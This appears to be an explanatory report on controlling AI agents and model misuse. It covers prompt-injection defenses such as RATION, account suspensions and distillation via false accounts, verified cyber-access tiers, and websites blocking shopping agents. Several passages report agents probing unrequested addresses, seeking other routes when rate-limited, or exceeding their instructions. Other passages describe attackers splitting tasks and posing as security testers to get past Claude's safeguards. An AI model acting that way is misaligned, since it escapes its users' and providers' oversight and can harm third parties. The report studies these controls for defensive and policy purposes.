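Across all of DTap, RATION reduced the attack success rate from 38.7% to 16.5%, and the agent completed slightly more tasks under attack with RATION than without protection. Progent, which nearly eliminated successful attacks on AgentDojo in its developers' tests, reduced the rate only to 31.1% on DTap. When attackers had a description of RATION and could learn from repeated attempts, their success rate on the telecom tasks rose from 6.4% to as much as 15.7%. All of the extra successes used a part of the agent's setup that RATION assumes nobody has tampered with. Protecting that part reduced the rate to 1.2%.

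The researchers also tested how agents respond when something goes wrong without an attacker. In one scenario, the web page the user had asked for did not exist. Unprotected agents behaved unsafely in 83.3% of runs, for example by probing addresses nobody had asked them to visit. In the other scenario, a website refused requests because of its own rate limit, and 11.1% of runs became unsafe. RATION reduced both figures to zero. The percentages could come from as few as 12 and 18 runs, so the zeros are weak evidence that the problem is solved. The second scenario does show that a rate limit can cause displacement, since some agents that the site turned away looked for another way in.

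### Two papers a month

arXiv, a free website where researchers post papers before peer review, introduced a rate limit on 1 October 2026 to cope with papers written with AI. The limit applies to the people who submit the papers. According to Gault (2026), each may now submit two papers per calendar month and have no more than three active submissions at a time. Moderators could already limit individual authors at their discretion.

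*Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) announced the limit on arXiv's behalf as a stopgap while the site improves its moderation. Before AI, the work of writing papers restricted how many a person could submit, and volunteers had to deal only with the few people who submitted far more than that. Monthly submissions then rose from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, and that month's papers produced almost 9,000 support requests.

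In October, the first month of the cap, submissions rose again to a record 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). The rise doesn't show that the cap failed, because nobody knows how many papers would have arrived without it. Submissions had grown by an average of about 2.8% a month over the previous two years, and at that pace October would have brought about 41,500. The real figure was 1.5% higher, so this comparison shows no reduction. But the comparison doesn't account for seasonal changes or ordinary variation between months, so the cap could have prevented a thousand papers or more without any visible effect on the total.

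A cap on each person's submissions also doesn't cap the total. At two papers each, about 21,100 people are enough to submit 42,152 papers. A paper counts only against the cap of the person who submits it, so ten co-authors who take turns can submit 20 papers a month. The blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to do this. Avasthi (2026), a scientist who opposes the cap, points out that arXiv advises co-authors to coordinate who submits, and that a business producing fake papers could also rotate submitters.

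The cap was meant to protect moderators' time, and the total number of submissions is a poor measure of that. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said in a statement quoted by Gault that a relatively small proportion of authors submit many low-quality papers, and that other people's papers can wait days or weeks as a result. Suppose 200 people had each submitted ten papers in September and the cap held them to two each in October. That would remove 1,600 of the papers moderators least want to read, but if everyone else submitted 9% more, the total would still match October's.

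To tell whether the cap worked, arXiv would need to compare, before and after it, how many papers the heaviest submitters sent, how many of their co-authors began to submit, and how long moderation took. A comparison with the previous year would be harder to interpret, because arXiv changed several other rules in that time. In January it began to require new authors to get an endorsement from an existing author, and in May it announced one-year bans for people who submit low-quality AI-written papers.

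The cap also blocks legitimate papers. Avasthi's examples are a laboratory that finishes three papers after two years of work and a student who wants to post the chapters of a thesis. Rejected papers count towards the limit, so one mistaken rejection uses up half of an author's monthly allowance. Avasthi would rather have arXiv use AI to check papers against their data and code. That would restrict bad papers instead of busy authors, but arXiv would again be relying on a classifier, which would make its own errors.

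### Limits on automated trading

Stock markets had to control fast, automated participants long before AI agents existed. Brokers can check orders before they reach an exchange and refuse those that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a set amount. Exchanges can cap the number of orders a trader sends for each completed trade (the order-to-trade ratio), or charge traders whose ratio is high. An active trader can still send many orders, as long as enough of them lead to trades. Exchanges also halt trading in a share or in the whole market after a sharp price movement. Since a halt applies to everyone, a trader can't avoid it by using several accounts.

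Simulations suggest that reducing order activity can both help and harm a market. In the artificial market of *Rock around the Clock* (2014), sudden crashes disappeared when traders cancelled very few of their orders. But in *Analysis of the Impact of High-Frequency Trading on Artificial Market Liquidity* (2020), less frequent orders tended to widen the gap between the best buying and selling prices, which makes trading more expensive. Because the traders were simulated, these results can't show how much a particular cap or halt would help or harm a real market.

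The loss at Knight Capital, an American broker, shows what can happen when nothing enforces a limit. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the country's stock markets, adopted a rule in 2010 requiring brokers to have controls that prevent erroneous orders and orders beyond preset financial thresholds. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how Knight broke that rule. The firm settled without admitting or denying the findings and paid a $12 million penalty.

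In July 2012 a technician installed new trading software on seven of Knight Capital's eight servers and missed the last one. That server still had an old program that split customers' orders into smaller ones. It originally counted the shares it bought or sold and stopped when an order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the software and never tested whether the old program still stopped.

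On the morning of 1 August, Knight's server received 212 customer orders and sent millions of orders to the market. In about 45 minutes, Knight made more than four million trades in 154 stocks. It ended up with unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion, counting both shares it had bought and shares it had sold without owning them, and eventually lost more than $460 million.

The account that collected these trades had a position limit of $2 million. At that morning's average pace, Knight's positions would have passed $2 million in about a second. But the limit was not connected to the software that sent orders, so the orders continued. Knight's monitoring tool depended on people watching it, did not display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy.

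Senior staff saw the positions building up as soon as the market opened, but took most of an hour to stop the buildup, partly because the account mixed trades from several sources and nobody could quickly tell where the positions came from. The response time *T* in the harm formula therefore has to include the time needed to find the cause and shut it off. Before trading began, an internal system at Knight had sent staff 97 emails that identified an error, but nobody acted on them (SEC, 2013).

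An ordinary rate limit might not have stopped Knight's mistaken orders. The system that sent them handled about 1% or more of all trading in listed US shares, so a limit loose enough for a normal day could have let many of them through. The SEC suggested comparing the orders that left the system with those that had entered it. With 212 orders coming in and millions going out, that check could have flagged the problem almost immediately. It resembles RATION's approach of judging an agent's activity by what the task should need. However, Knight would also have needed software that stopped the orders instead of asking the faulty program to reconsider.

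## Suspended accounts and restricted access to models

A provider that finds someone misusing its model can suspend the account. It can also refuse whole groups of customers in advance, based on where they are or who owns them. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) explains that the company does not sell access to Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries in other countries. A provider can also let anyone use the model but limit risky tasks, such as testing whether a weakness in a computer network is real, to people whose identity it has checked.

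Most suspensions are routine. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 1.45 million banned accounts for the second half of 2025, or nearly 8,000 a day, so staff can't have looked closely at more than a small share. The total is a poor measure of how much misuse the bans stopped, because one organisation may hold thousands of accounts.

### From the first warning to a suspension

Serious cases take longer, and Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes the usual sequence. The first warning comes from a classifier, the company's staff, a partner or published reporting. Investigators then work out what the user was doing and, if they can, who the user is. After that, the company bans the accounts and uses what it learned to improve detection.

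A user can keep working while the provider investigates. Suspending every account at the first warning would prevent this, but many of the suspended customers would be honest, because serious misuse is rare. An early suspension can also alert a group that it is being watched before the provider has found the group's other accounts.

An espionage campaign in 2025 shows how much attackers can do before their accounts are suspended. In mid-September, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code to try to break into about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The group, which Anthropic believes was sponsored by the Chinese state, succeeded in a handful of cases. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the work, while people chose the targets and approved the main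 steps.

The group's software divided each attack into small technical tasks that looked legitimate separately, and its operators told Claude that they worked for security companies testing their clients' defences. Their sustained activity eventually led to their detection. But it takes time for activity to look sustained, so a suspension on those grounds was likely to come after the first break-ins.

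Anthropic investigated for ten days and banned the group's accounts as it found them. The bans stopped the group from using Claude through those accounts, but they could not remove intruders from the victims' networks, and the group appears to have given other teams some of its access to those networks. Only the victims could shut the intruders out, so Anthropic also notified the affected organisations.

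Ranking accounts by the number of attack techniques they used would not have put this espionage group at the top. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. The median account had used Claude for 16 techniques from a standard catalogue of attack methods. The espionage group had used it for 30, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts and fewer than several low-risk ones. The group was more dangerous because its software linked the techniques into a nearly automatic attack.

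### What the suspensions stopped

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The cases show how far some operations had got before Anthropic disrupted them and what a ban could not take away from the operators. Anthropic chose the most notable cases, so they can't be used to estimate how often suspensions generally work.

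| Operation | How Anthropic found it | Progress before the ban | What the ban left in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-Russian radio content in the Central African Republic | Tip from investigators who track the Wagner Group | Daily broadcasts | The radio station |
| Political posts in Kenya | Tip from OpenAI | Batches of 50 posts, with no real audience | Any accounts with other providers |
| Platform serving virologists in countries where Anthropic offers no service | A filter blocked a grant application | Dozens of researchers served | An operator who returned within days |
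| Rocket and missile software in Yemen | Internal investigation | A test firing, which apparently failed | Simulation software that runs without Claude |
| Fake news for rural Bangladesh | Internal investigation | At least 300 false stories, using 29 accounts | An operator likely to open new accounts |

The Kenyan case began when OpenAI, while enforcing its own rules, noticed repeat offenders and told Anthropic, which then found the operation on Claude. People banned by one provider may therefore turn up at another, which may not recognise them unless the first shares what it knows.

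Some bans came early enough to prevent most of the harm. In June 2026 Anthropic banned an account that was building a system to profile social media users in Iran and the Persian Gulf, apparently for a commercial surveillance company. The system was still being piloted, and Anthropic found no evidence that anyone had used its later stages against real people.

A consultant in Mali used Claude to build a surveillance platform covering about 25 million SIM cards for the state intelligence service. A later ban ended the consultant's design work but not the surveillance, because the platform runs on local computers with a local AI model.

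An app studio used Claude to write messages from fake people on dating apps. In two weeks of April 2026, more than 4,700 invented personas talked to at least 25,000 people. The studio needs a model for every message, so a ban interrupts its business immediately, at least until it finds new accounts or another model. Suspension works best against harm like this, which needs the model every day, and does much less once the model has helped to make something that works without it.

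Stolen access is harder to suspend because the account belongs to an honest customer. The provider has to distinguish the thief's requests from the customer's, and cancelling the key also interrupts the customer's service. Attackers linked to ShinyHunters, an extortion group, used one victim's stolen Claude key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A lone activist used only stolen keys in a month-long campaign against European political parties and related organisations, and got into at least 14 of 42 targets.

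### Copying Claude through false accounts

Rival AI companies have tested Anthropic's regional ban much harder than any lone attacker. They want large numbers of Claude's answers to train their own models, a method called distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 false accounts. The companies went through resellers that manage large networks of accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of other customers. Whenever Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

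The three companies had not responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. All the figures come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses and supports US limits on chip exports to China.

DeepSeek and Moonshot were still using Claude on a large scale months after Anthropic exposed and banned them in February. Anthropic had attributed about 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek by February, and counted more than 12.1 million in 14 days of July. For Moonshot, it had counted 3.4 million by February, and counted more than 23 million between May and July. Better detection may explain part of the increase.

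The largest campaign came from Alibaba, with more than 151 million exchanges between May and July. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool.

Dividing the traffic by the number of accounts gives a rough idea of how well a cap on each account would have worked.

| Company | Period | Exchanges | Accounts | Average per account per day |
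|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Alibaba | Busiest day | Nearly 3,000,000 | Over 3,500 | About 860 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | About 13 |
| Moonshot | 10 days | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | About 6 |

A cap of 100 exchanges a day per account would have forced Alibaba to use about 30,000 accounts on its busiest day instead of 3,500. It would not have affected Moonshot or Xiaomi if they spread their traffic evenly. It would also have stopped many honest customers, because an agent can make hundreds of calls on a single task.

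Anthropic now tries to trace false accounts to the organisation behind them and ban them all at once. It can also require suspicious users to verify their identity, and bans those who fail. These measures should make new accounts harder to get, though a company can hide its ownership. Anthropic says MiniMax set up a shell company with no obvious link to itself to resell access to American models and collect the conversations.

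In one case, safeguards on the model worked better than the ban on the company. Zhipu, another Chinese developer, gave up trying to copy Claude Fable's hacking abilities after Anthropic's cyber safeguards spoiled its results. Its staff switched to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker.

### Access for verified users

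A security specialist testing a fix may need the same attack code as a criminal. Filters can't distinguish the two by the text alone, so providers have begun to check who is asking.

OpenAI started its trusted access programme in February 2026 with *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). In April it announced that it would expand the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams that defend important software. *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) promises objective criteria, such as identity checks, so that OpenAI does not arbitrarily decide who may defend themselves. Individuals verify their identity online, and companies apply on behalf of their teams. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted this approach with Anthropic's decision to give Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, to only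 about 40 organisations.

By May there were three levels of access, which OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes.

| Level | Who qualifies | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Anyone | General work, with the standard safeguards |
| GPT-5.5 with trusted access | Verified defenders | Most defensive work, such as analysing malware and checking repairs |
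| GPT-5.5-Cyber | A smaller group, after stronger checks | Authorised attacks that test an organisation's defences |

Even verified defenders could not use GPT-5.5 to steal passwords or attack other people's systems. OpenAI also required members with access to its most permissive models to protect their accounts against phishing, which makes sense because criminals already try to get into restricted models. One group attacked about thirty AI companies in four days and tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, all of which failed.

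In August OpenAI reorganised the programme into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that in tests the ordinary version of GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5% of requests for advanced security work, the Blue version answered 2%, and GPT-5.6-Cyber, which only Red members can use, answered 95%.

The ordinary version and Blue differ surprisingly little. According to Axios, Blue gives access to GPT-5.6 Sol without its system-level cyber safeguards. If so, the model itself refuses nearly all of the tested requests, and removing the outside filters makes little difference. But the test covered only advanced work, so it doesn't measure how often Blue refuses the code reviews and malware analysis for which OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* recommends it.

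Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* reports that OpenAI acknowledges its default safeguards can block legitimate defensive work. Many defenders have complained of high refusal rates. Judging verified access also requires knowing how many honest defenders fail the checks or never apply. The "thousands" in OpenAI's April announcement doesn't show this, because it describes the programme's intended size. Cost may also keep out some smaller organisations. In September, OpenAI committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for people who protect essential services (*Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*).

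Anthropic has a similar Cyber Verification Program. Anthropic's most capable models block clearly prohibited work, such as developing ransomware. Guru and colleagues write that riskier work with both defensive and criminal uses goes through the programme.

Anthropic argues that verified access is the only safe way to offer its models' strongest abilities in biology. Two of its cases involved researchers who used Claude to study or redesign toxins, work that might have led to medicines or to poisons. Most of this work passed the filters because Anthropic had designed them to keep novices from making known weapons. A filter strict enough to stop it would also stop much ordinary drug research.

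Checking a biologist's identity would not be enough, however, because an honest scientist could pass every check and still contribute to a weapon. The provider would also have to assess the institution and the project. Anthropic banned one researcher for planning risky bird flu experiments from an unsupported country, although the researcher worked in what the company calls a credible institutional context. Anthropic also notes that most of the thousands of scientists in the Soviet Union's biological weapons programme believed they were doing basic or defensive research.

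It would also have to keep records. The virology platform reached Claude through a service that stored no conversations, which made misuse harder to detect. OpenAI says it may limit access to its more permissive security models for customers who want the same privacy. If it does, some legitimate users will have to choose between confidentiality and the more permissive model.

### Whether bans only move misuse elsewhere

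Someone who runs a downloaded model on their own computer has no account to suspend, and no provider can read their requests. Critics of bans can argue that bans therefore drive the worst users to where providers cannot see them, while honest users put up with refusals and identity checks.

Several of Anthropic's cases support this view. The surveillance platform in Mali already runs on a local model. A Chinese developer of electronic warfare software used a self-hosted model alongside Claude. Before it was banned, the virology platform already used a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse, and its operator developed this rerouting further after the ban. Distillation makes the problem worse because it can transfer some of Claude's abilities to a downloadable model without transferring its safeguards.

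Bans can still prevent harm when users are able to switch to another model, because switching takes time and money and the replacement may be worse. Suppose bans interrupt 90 harmful projects, and 60 of them move to a downloadable model. If only half of those 60 can be completed with that model, the bans have prevented 60 of the 90 projects, including the 30 that never moved and the 30 that failed after moving.

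The behaviour of banned users suggests that the replacements are often worse. The operator of the virology platform went to the trouble of regaining access to Claude within days. Alibaba and Moonshot make capable models of their own, yet used thousands of false accounts to reach Claude. They would have had little reason to do so if other models served them equally well. Their success also shows that the bans were weak.

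The bird flu case is better evidence that restricting someone to weaker models reduces the help they get. Filters on Anthropic's stronger models confined the researcher to two of its weakest, Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, for several weeks and thousands of messages. Anthropic judged that the help was mainly clerical and much less than a stronger model would have given. This is the company's own estimate, and there is no comparison to test it against. The restriction also came from filters, before any ban.

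Getting round a ban can also be expensive or risky. A Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group advertised cheap access to Claude, but secretly connected buyers to a different model and stole their login details. Buyers can't easily check what unofficial resellers are selling them.

Nobody knows what share of banned users give up, because Anthropic can observe only what happens on Claude. Its statistics on banned accounts provide little evidence that serious attackers are staying away. Among the 832 accounts that Guru and colleagues studied, the share with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Better detection may explain some of the rise, and the sample includes only accounts that Anthropic caught and could describe in detail.

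The value of a delay depends on whether anyone can use it to prepare. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the first of its models that it classes as having critical hacking abilities, to Daybreak customers before other users, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026). If a downloadable model reached the same level six months later, defenders with early access would have had six months to find and repair weaknesses. The people whose calls the Malian government monitors could do much less to prepare in that time.

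## Websites and apps that shut agents out

A website's owner can refuse to serve an agent, but can't suspend the agent's account with its model provider. In September and October 2026, Amazon, Delta Air Lines, JPMorgan Chase and many others turned away personal agents, which shop, book and manage accounts across the web for one user. Such a ban works only if the site recognises agents, and an agent using a person's own browser and password looks much like that person.

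### What a site can do

The weakest measure is a robots.txt file, a request that the owner posts at a fixed address on the site. It lists which automated visitors (bots) may read which pages and how long they should wait between pages. Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, trace the format to 1994 and point out that it isn't legally binding. A bot that ignores the file can still get the page. The owner also has to know the name of every bot to exclude, or else ban all bots, including the search engine bots that bring in readers.

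Terms of service can ban agents without naming them. The terms give the owner of a site or app grounds to close a customer's account or sue, but they don't block requests.

Bot-detection software can block requests from visitors it suspects are not people, or make them solve a puzzle. It judges visitors by their network address, the browser they appear to use, and their clicks and pauses. However, Kim and colleagues note that bots can change their network addresses and that AI now solves the puzzles easily.

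A login keeps out agents that have no account, but it doesn't stop an agent whose user has given it the password. A site can also reserve access for companies that pay for a licence.

As a last resort, a site can sue the company that makes the agent. A court order can work even when no software can detect the agent, because the order binds the company. However, lawsuits are slow, and the site has to know which company makes the agent and have a case that the law supports.

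### Which bots read robots.txt

Many website owners have tightened their robots.txt files since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. *The Liabilities of Robots.txt* (2025) counts 143 named bots that sites used to allow and have since banned, and 71 domains that ban every bot. Amazon has added bots from Meta, Google, Huawei and Mistral to the list of bots it bans, according to Digiday's *Amazon quietly blocks AI bots from Meta, Google, Huawei and more*.

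Kim and colleagues collected records from 36 websites over 40 days in February and March 2025 to find out whether bots obey robots.txt. On one busy site, they tried three versions of the file for two weeks each, and bots complied less as the rules became stricter. Crawlers for AI search, which collect pages in bulk, rarely read the file. AI assistants and bots that gather training data complied more than ordinary search engines' crawlers, but less than bots that help sites improve their search rankings.

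An earlier test found better compliance with robots.txt. Seven AI bots visited one research team's site, and all six whose operators had promised to respect the file did so. But seven bots are too few to outweigh the larger study. Neither study provides much evidence about bots that hide their names, and Kim and colleagues found that some apparent violations came from bots using another bot's name.

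An AI assistant may also fetch a page in response to a user's question about it. Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of fetching in *Fetch, Read, Reuse*. Between 15 September and 10 November 2026, they asked AI services questions about pages on two websites of their own and logged every request.

| Company | Name its fetcher gives | Reads robots.txt? | Requests per question (median) |
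|---|---|---|---:|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT-User | No | 1 |
| Anthropic | Claude-User | Yes, before 99.9% of page requests | 1 |
| xAI | An ordinary Mac browser | No | 6 |

The test sites' files allowed every visitor, so the study doesn't show whether Anthropic's fetcher obeys a ban. But a fetcher that never reads the file can't follow its rules unless the company learns them some other way.

OpenAI's documentation states that "robots.txt rules may not apply" to this fetcher because a person starts each request. Nobody expects an ordinary browser to read robots.txt before it opens a page. Chen and colleagues reply that the fetcher is arguably a bot because it hands the page to software instead of a person. No rule yet settles whether robots.txt applies to such fetchers, so each company decides for itself.

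Blocking fetchers at the server worked better than asking them to comply. When a test site returned a "forbidden" error, the OpenAI and Anthropic fetchers stopped after one attempt. xAI's fetcher sent between 4 and 14 requests, but not all of them were retries, because it normally sends several at once. None of the services waited when a site's response specified a delay, so a site that wants a rate limit has to enforce it at the server.

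### Amazon v. Perplexity

In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity, whose Comet web browser has an optional AI assistant that can shop for its user. Amazon had told Perplexity before Comet's release that it would not allow the company's AI products in its store. According to MediaPost's *Amazon To Perplexity Agents*, Amazon's main complaint was that the assistant did not identify itself when it made a purchase. If the assistant had given a recognisable name, Amazon could have blocked it.

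Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. The CFAA punishes anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) summarises a useful precedent for Amazon, Facebook's case against a company called Power Ventures. In 2016 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court in the western United States, held in that case that a site may revoke an outside company's access even if users have shared their passwords with that company.

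On 9 March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to keep its assistant out of customers' Amazon accounts while the case continued. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the court reasoned that Amazon had not authorised the access and the customer's permission could not replace Amazon's. The order had little practical effect because the courts suspended it while Perplexity appealed.

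The Ninth Circuit threw out the order on 4 August. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (Smith, 2026), the court concluded that the customer accesses Amazon's computers, with the assistant's help. It reasoned that the CFAA applies to a person or company, so the assistant, which is a tool, could not be the party accessing them. Accessing a computer means entering it, and Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. Comet runs on the customer's own computer and requests pages from Amazon from there. The assistant sends screenshots of those pages to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on what to do next.

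Smith gave two further reasons for caution. The CFAA is mainly a criminal law, so courts read its ambiguous words in the defendant's favour. And if Perplexity were committing a crime, customers who used the assistant might be guilty of helping.

Amazon had argued that Perplexity was responsible because its servers direct the assistant. This is a serious argument, since a customer who asks for a lamp under $50 doesn't choose the individual clicks. The ruling gives more weight to which computer sends the request than to which one decides its content. That may be a reasonable reading of a law against breaking into computers, but it means a change in a product's design could change the result.

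On 10 September the Ninth Circuit rejected a further request from Amazon and left its August ruling in place, MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports. The case continues. The August ruling concerned only a temporary order, and Amazon has since filed an amended complaint.

### An agent on the company's own servers

Two days before that refusal, Meta launched a personal agent called Muse. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that each user's agent runs on a virtual machine, a simulated computer, in Meta's cloud. PPC Land's *Meta puts an AI agent that buys things inside WhatsApp, US only* (2026) reports that the agent has its own browser and pays with a new card number for each purchase.

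| | Comet's assistant | Muse |
|---|---|---|
| Where the browser runs | The customer's computer | Meta's cloud |
| Whose computer contacts the shop | The customer's | Meta's |
| Who accesses the shop under the CFAA | The customer, on the facts of the August ruling | Undecided |

Meta lacks the central fact in Perplexity's favour, because a computer in Meta's cloud does contact the shop. Meta could answer that it only lends the customer a computer. Someone who opens Amazon in a browser on a rented cloud machine is still the shopper, and Muse also follows its user's instructions and asks before it spends money. The worry about turning customers into criminals would also apply to Muse.

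The Ninth Circuit's ruling covers only agents that run on a shopper's own machine, as *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) correctly says. The court expressly left open whether a company could control its assistant so closely that the company itself counts as entering the site. Amazon would probably have a stronger case against Meta than it had against Perplexity, but the outcome is hard to predict.

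The court also did not decide whether Perplexity would have needed Amazon's authorisation if it had accessed the site, or whether Amazon could win under other laws, such as laws on civil wrongs. In a footnote, the court confirmed that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. The ruling does not require sites to let agents in, so Amazon remained free to block them with software.

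### The refusals of autumn 2026

Amazon blocked Meta's AI assistant, Muse, within two weeks of its launch. *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) reported on 20 September that Amazon gave security, privacy and transparency as its reasons. Amazon had first asked Meta to remove Amazon's site from the assistant, and Meta had refused. Muse users then began to see an automatic message on Amazon about access by an unauthorised agent, according to *Amazon blocks shoppers who use Meta’s latest AI agent* (Kitson, 2026).

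Amazon could not use robots.txt to block Meta's AI agent Muse because Muse gave no bot name to list, so the company relied on its Conditions of Use (Manic, 2026, *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say*). TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon plans to block agents from Google and OpenAI as well. Insurify has also blocked Muse, as Hemenway (2026) reported on 24 September in *Online Insurance Marketplace Insurify Blocks Meta's Personal AI Agent Muse*.

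More refusals followed in October.

| Date | Company | What it refused | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 October | Yelp | Agents whose makers don't pay for its data | Payment |
| 13 October | JPMorgan Chase | Some services that use customers' passwords | Security |
| 14 October | Makers of 155 Chinese apps | Automated use by the Doubao phone assistant | None reported |
| By 18 October | Delta Air Lines | Booking tickets for users | None reported |
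| By 18 October | Charles Schwab | Access to client accounts | Security |

Slashdot's *Websites Are Closing Their Doors to AI Agents* (2026), an extract from a report in The Verge, describes the restrictions that Yelp and Delta placed on agents. On 28 October, Schwab's chief executive, Rick Wurster, confirmed that the broker was blocking agents that tried to log in for clients (Cohen, 2026, *Schwab CEO says firm is blocking rogue AI agents from client accounts*).

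Axios reported that some agents had already reached customers' bank accounts and appeared to exceed their instructions, according to EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026). Reuters could not immediately verify the report.

Doubao, made by TikTok's owner ByteDance, differs from Muse in that it operates the apps on a user's phone. ByteDance created a protocol that lets app makers declare whether they allow this. The Chinese technology publication 智东西 reports in *Muse豆包遭集体“拉黑”，AI还能替我办事吗？* (2026) that the makers of 155 apps refused. These apps include WeChat and 65 others from Tencent, 23 from Alibaba, and two rival AI products, Kimi and DeepSeek. The report doesn't give the number of apps whose makers agreed, so a refusal rate can't be calculated.

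### Blocks that nobody intended

Some users had trouble checking out at Walmart with Muse, although Walmart had agreed to let Muse shop on its site. Bot detection is a more likely cause than a deliberate block. 智东西 quotes Chris Canal, the head of the AI safety testing company EquiStamp, who points out that agents can set off many defences meant to stop fraud and hacking.

Google has also reportedly suspended some Muse users' accounts, citing "suspicious activity". An agent that logs in from a data centre and works quickly through a mailbox may look like a thief with a stolen password. Such a suspension is a false block if the site permits the agent, and it can lock out the account's owner as well as the agent.

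Outsiders can find it hard to tell whether a site blocked an agent deliberately or by accident. Users report that their agents no longer work on Cars.com or on the site of the US railway company Amtrak, but this doesn't show whether either company changed its policy. A block may also continue after its cause is gone. Chen and colleagues found that AI search services sometimes stored a failed attempt to fetch a page and kept leaving that page out of answers after the site had fixed the fault.

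### Security and business reasons

Banks have the clearest security reason for shutting agents out. An agent with a customer's password can do nearly everything the customer can, and a mistaken transfer may be impossible to reverse. JPMorgan's restriction targets services that share passwords, which suggests that the bank objects at least partly to the method of access. But a bank may also prefer its customers to use its own app, where it can offer them other products.

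Yelp's motive for shutting agents out is mainly commercial, since it admits agents whose makers pay. OpenAI licensed Yelp's content in July (MediaPost, *OpenAI Licenses Content From Yelp, Seems To Be Building Ad Network*, 2026), and by August ChatGPT users could reserve restaurant tables through Yelp (PYMNTS, *Yelp Lets Users Book Tables From Within ChatGPT*, 2026). A licence can also include security conditions, but Yelp would not need to charge for access if security were its only concern.

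Amazon's security and commercial motives are harder to separate. In the Perplexity case, the Ninth Circuit called Amazon's evidence of security risks weak. Only one of the risks that Amazon's expert described involved a shopping site, and that site wasn't Amazon. The finding doesn't directly apply to Muse, which is a different product. But Amazon has a clear commercial interest in both cases, because it sells advertising to brands and an agent may skip the advertisements. It also sells its own AI agents.

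Amazon has been less strict about consent when its own software does the shopping. Bloomberg Government's *Amazon AI Tool Offers Merchants’ Products Without Their Consent* (2026) describes the case of Sarah Burzio, who sold stationery but not on Amazon. An experimental Amazon tool had copied her product listings and was placing orders on her site for Amazon's customers. Burzio didn't mind the extra orders at first, but then customers began to complain. The case weakens Amazon's argument that an outside agent should respect a shop's decision not to take part, though it doesn't show that Muse is safe.

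The reasons probably vary among the 155 Chinese apps. Alipay handles money and has an obvious security reason to refuse Doubao, while DeepSeek competes with ByteDance in AI. An unnamed industry insider told 智东西 that security is the surface reason and that the real conflict is over traffic, because large apps earn money from the time people spend in them.

### An agent that looks like its user

A site can recognise an agent most easily when the agent gives its name. Otherwise, it has to look for other signs, such as the network address. An agent that runs in a company's cloud may use that company's addresses, which a site can block as a group. Perplexity's Comet sends requests from the customer's own computer, with the customer's login and home network address. This design helped Perplexity in court, and it also makes the assistant harder to detect.

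A site may not recognise an agent that runs in the cloud. Chen and colleagues traced xAI's requests to more than a thousand networks. In a random sample of 100, only 38 came from hosting companies, so blocking data centres would have missed most of them.

Sites can also look for agents by studying visitors' behaviour. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) describes an attempt to tell different AI agents apart by the timing of their requests, technical details of their connections and the way they use a page. Banks look at similar signs, including where a visitor clicks and how long it pauses, to find agents in customers' accounts. This takes time, because an agent has to act before a site can study its behaviour.

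Detection also blocks some people. Suppose a bank receives a million logins a day and agents make 2% of them. If its software catches 90% of the agents and wrongly flags 1% of the people, it blocks 18,000 agents and 9,800 people. About a third of the blocked logins come from people. Most of the 18,000 agents may also be doing what their users asked, so the share of blocks that prevent any harm could be much smaller than the remaining two-thirds.

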